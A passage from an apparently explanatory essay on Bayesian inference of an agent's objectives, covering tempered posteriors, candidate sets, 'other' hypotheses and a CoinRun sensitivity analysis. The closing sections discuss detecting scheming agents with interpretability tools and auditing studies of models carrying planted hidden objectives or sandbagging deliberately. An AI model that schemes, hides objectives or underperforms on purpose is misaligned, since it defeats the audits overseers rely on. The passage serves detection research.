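where xᵢ is the next observation and R is a draw from the tempered posterior given the earlier ones. Standard Bayesian scoring would average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm, which rewards a mixture whose members predict badly on their own. Taking the logarithm first penalises it.

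There is no agreed way to choose the learning rate η. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, propose using a predictive check. However, *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports that their check can't distinguish between learning rates on a standard Gaussian linear model. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) still lists how to choose η in practice as an open question.

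With enough data, the choice of η may hardly affect predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that once the posterior concentrates on one candidate, any η within a fixed positive range leads to nearly the same predictions. Tempering therefore can't correct bad predictions that come from the closest candidate itself. It helped in the curve-fitting example because the standard posterior had not concentrated on the closest candidate.

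Tempering also gives the prior more influence, which helps only if the prior is more trustworthy than the likelihood. The household robot's prior came from 98 earlier people. After a new person had let the muddy dog onto the sofa twice, the robot still put the probability that this person minds at 55%. Tempering with η = 0.5 would have left it at 92%.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a similar exponent for a different reason. Its search for a reward function compares candidates by their likelihood ratio, which can be so extreme that the prior has no effect unless the method shrinks the ratio.

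### Adding candidates

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a richer candidate set when β is very low for every objective, though this would take more data and computation. They also warn that one correction is too little evidence to identify a missing feature. For example, someone who pushes a cup away from their body also pushes it away from their chair and their book. If the robot learns a new feature from that push alone, it needs a prior to choose between distance from the body, the chair and the book. Pushes from another seat, or without the book, could show which distance matters.

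A nonparametric prior allows the number of possible objectives to grow with the data. One such prior, the Dirichlet process, gives the next person a probability of

c / (n + c)

of having an objective unlike those of the n earlier people, where the analyst chooses c. With c = 1 and n = 98, this is about 1%. The analyst must also specify a distribution from which new objectives come, so objectives that this distribution excludes remain impossible. The Gaussian process that Levine and colleagues used has a similar limit. It allows any smooth reward function of the listed features, but no reward that depends on an unlisted one.

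Reserving some probability for "other" requires defining what "other" means, because Bayes' rule can't update that probability without a value for P(D | other), the probability of the data if the objective is none of the listed candidates.

In the 60% example with β fixed, suppose the observer gives "other" a prior of 1% and splits the rest evenly between the two named candidates. If "other" means that the agent's long-run rate of choosing A could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, a particular record with 60 A's in 100 choices has probability

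1 / [101 × C(100, 60)]

The observed choices are about 400 times as probable under "other" as under the better named candidate, and the posterior for "other" is 89%. If the observer instead takes "other" to mean an agent that picks A 10% of the time, its posterior is practically zero.

The same thing happens with a trained agent in ordinary CoinRun levels, where an agent with either the coin or the edge objective would be expected to finish 90% of the time. Suppose "other" has a prior of 0.1 and the agent finishes ten levels in a row. The probability of "other" then depends on how often the observer assumes an agent with some other objective would finish. If they assume 50%, it falls to 0.0003. If they assume 90%, it stays at 0.1, and if they assume 99%, it rises to 0.22.

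Bobu and colleagues had to make an assumption of this kind to calculate p. They assume that an unexplained push produces feature totals that follow a bell curve centred on those of the robot's current plan. If the curve is far too wide or far too narrow, the probability that a push is unexplained drops to zero and the robot learns from every push. They recommend calibrating the width on recorded pushes where the experimenters know what the person was trying to correct.

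"Other" has no reward function for a robot to maximise, so even with a sensible likelihood, the designer has to specify a fallback for when "other" becomes probable. The robot could stop, ask or follow the person's instructions, for example.

### Recomputing the answer

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation under several priors and candidate sets to measure how much the conclusion changes. Suppose developers have watched a trained agent finish ordinary CoinRun levels and want to know whether it would prefer the end of the level to a coin placed elsewhere. They start with two features, the coin and the edge. Someone then adds the wall, which stays at the edge when the coin moves.

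If the three weights are independent standard Gaussians conditioned on summing to 1, the coin weight has mean 1/3 and variance 2/3. The agent prefers the end of the level if the coin weight is below 1/2, which has probability 58%. The table gives the probabilities under this and other priors, with and without the wall.

| Prior | Coin and edge | Coin, edge and wall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights | 50% | 58% |
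| Uniform weights between −1 and 1 | 50% | 56% |
| One goal only, all equally likely | 50% | 67% |
| Half on the coin, half on everything at the end | 50% | 50% |
| Based on small agents, with 90% confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Simplicity, with the coin ten bits shorter than each alternative | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Adding the wall changes the answer by at most 17 percentage points, while changing the prior can move it from 0.1% to 73%. Suppose again that releasing the agent is worth 1 if it pursues the coin and −20 if it pursues the end of the level. Releasing it untested then makes sense only if the probability that it pursues the end of the level is below 1/21, or about 5%. Under five of the six priors, the developers should hold it back, with or without the wall. They therefore need to decide whether to trust a description language in which the coin is so much simpler, but not how to treat the wall.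 The CoinRun experiments are a good reason to distrust that language.

Including the wall as a candidate matters more if the developers plan a level where the coin, the edge and the wall are in different places. Under the Gaussian prior, the agent has a one-in-three chance of preferring each. An analyst who lists only the coin and the edge would expect the agent to head for the wall only by mistake.

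The range of answers covers only the priors and candidates that someone thought to include. It also has no probabilities attached, so an extreme prior can widen it even if nobody has a good reason to hold that prior.

### When the missing objective fits perfectly

In one of Bobu and colleagues' tests, participants again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but started from a different position. Some of their paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop, and one of these made the robot highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants went past the laptop on the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and the robot correctly remained unsure about what they wanted.

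Predictive checks miss an omitted objective that fits the behaviour as well as a listed one, and so do the other tests. The estimate of β is high, and a robot that checks for senseless orders finds none. Tempering raises the two equal likelihoods to the same power, so their odds stay at the prior odds. Reserving probability for "other" keeps the observer from becoming certain of a named objective, if the analyst assumes that "other" predicts the behaviour equally well, but it doesn't identify the missing objective.

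A robot can ask a person what its candidate set is missing. For a trained system, developers can look for missing candidates in the training record. In CoinRun, they could search the levels for every feature that always accompanied the coin, and would find the wall as well as the edge. They could also check whether any levels separated these features, which matters because even a small share of such levels can change what an agent learns.

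Evidence from inside the system can help distinguish objectives that predict the same behaviour. In the earlier example of a more capable agent, scheming was one sixth as probable as the coin objective after the tests with moved coins. Suppose an interpretability tool, which examines a network's internal states, flags 80% of schemers and 5% of agents that want coins. If these are the only two objectives considered, a flag would raise the probability of scheming from 14% to 73%, and no flag would lower it to about 3%.

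To estimate such rates, researchers need systems whose objectives they already know. They can plant a hidden objective in some models, leave others unaltered, and ask auditors to tell them apart. Work on auditing includes *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns systems that deliberately perform below their ability. Bou and colleagues also relied on a known objective when they checked an inferred reward against the one they had used in training.

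An audit needs many models to estimate rates precisely. If a tool flags none of 20 unaltered models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is still 14%. At that rate, a flag would raise the probability of scheming to 49% instead of 73%. The rates also may not apply to an objective that arose by accident, since a model could represent it differently from an objective that researchers planted.
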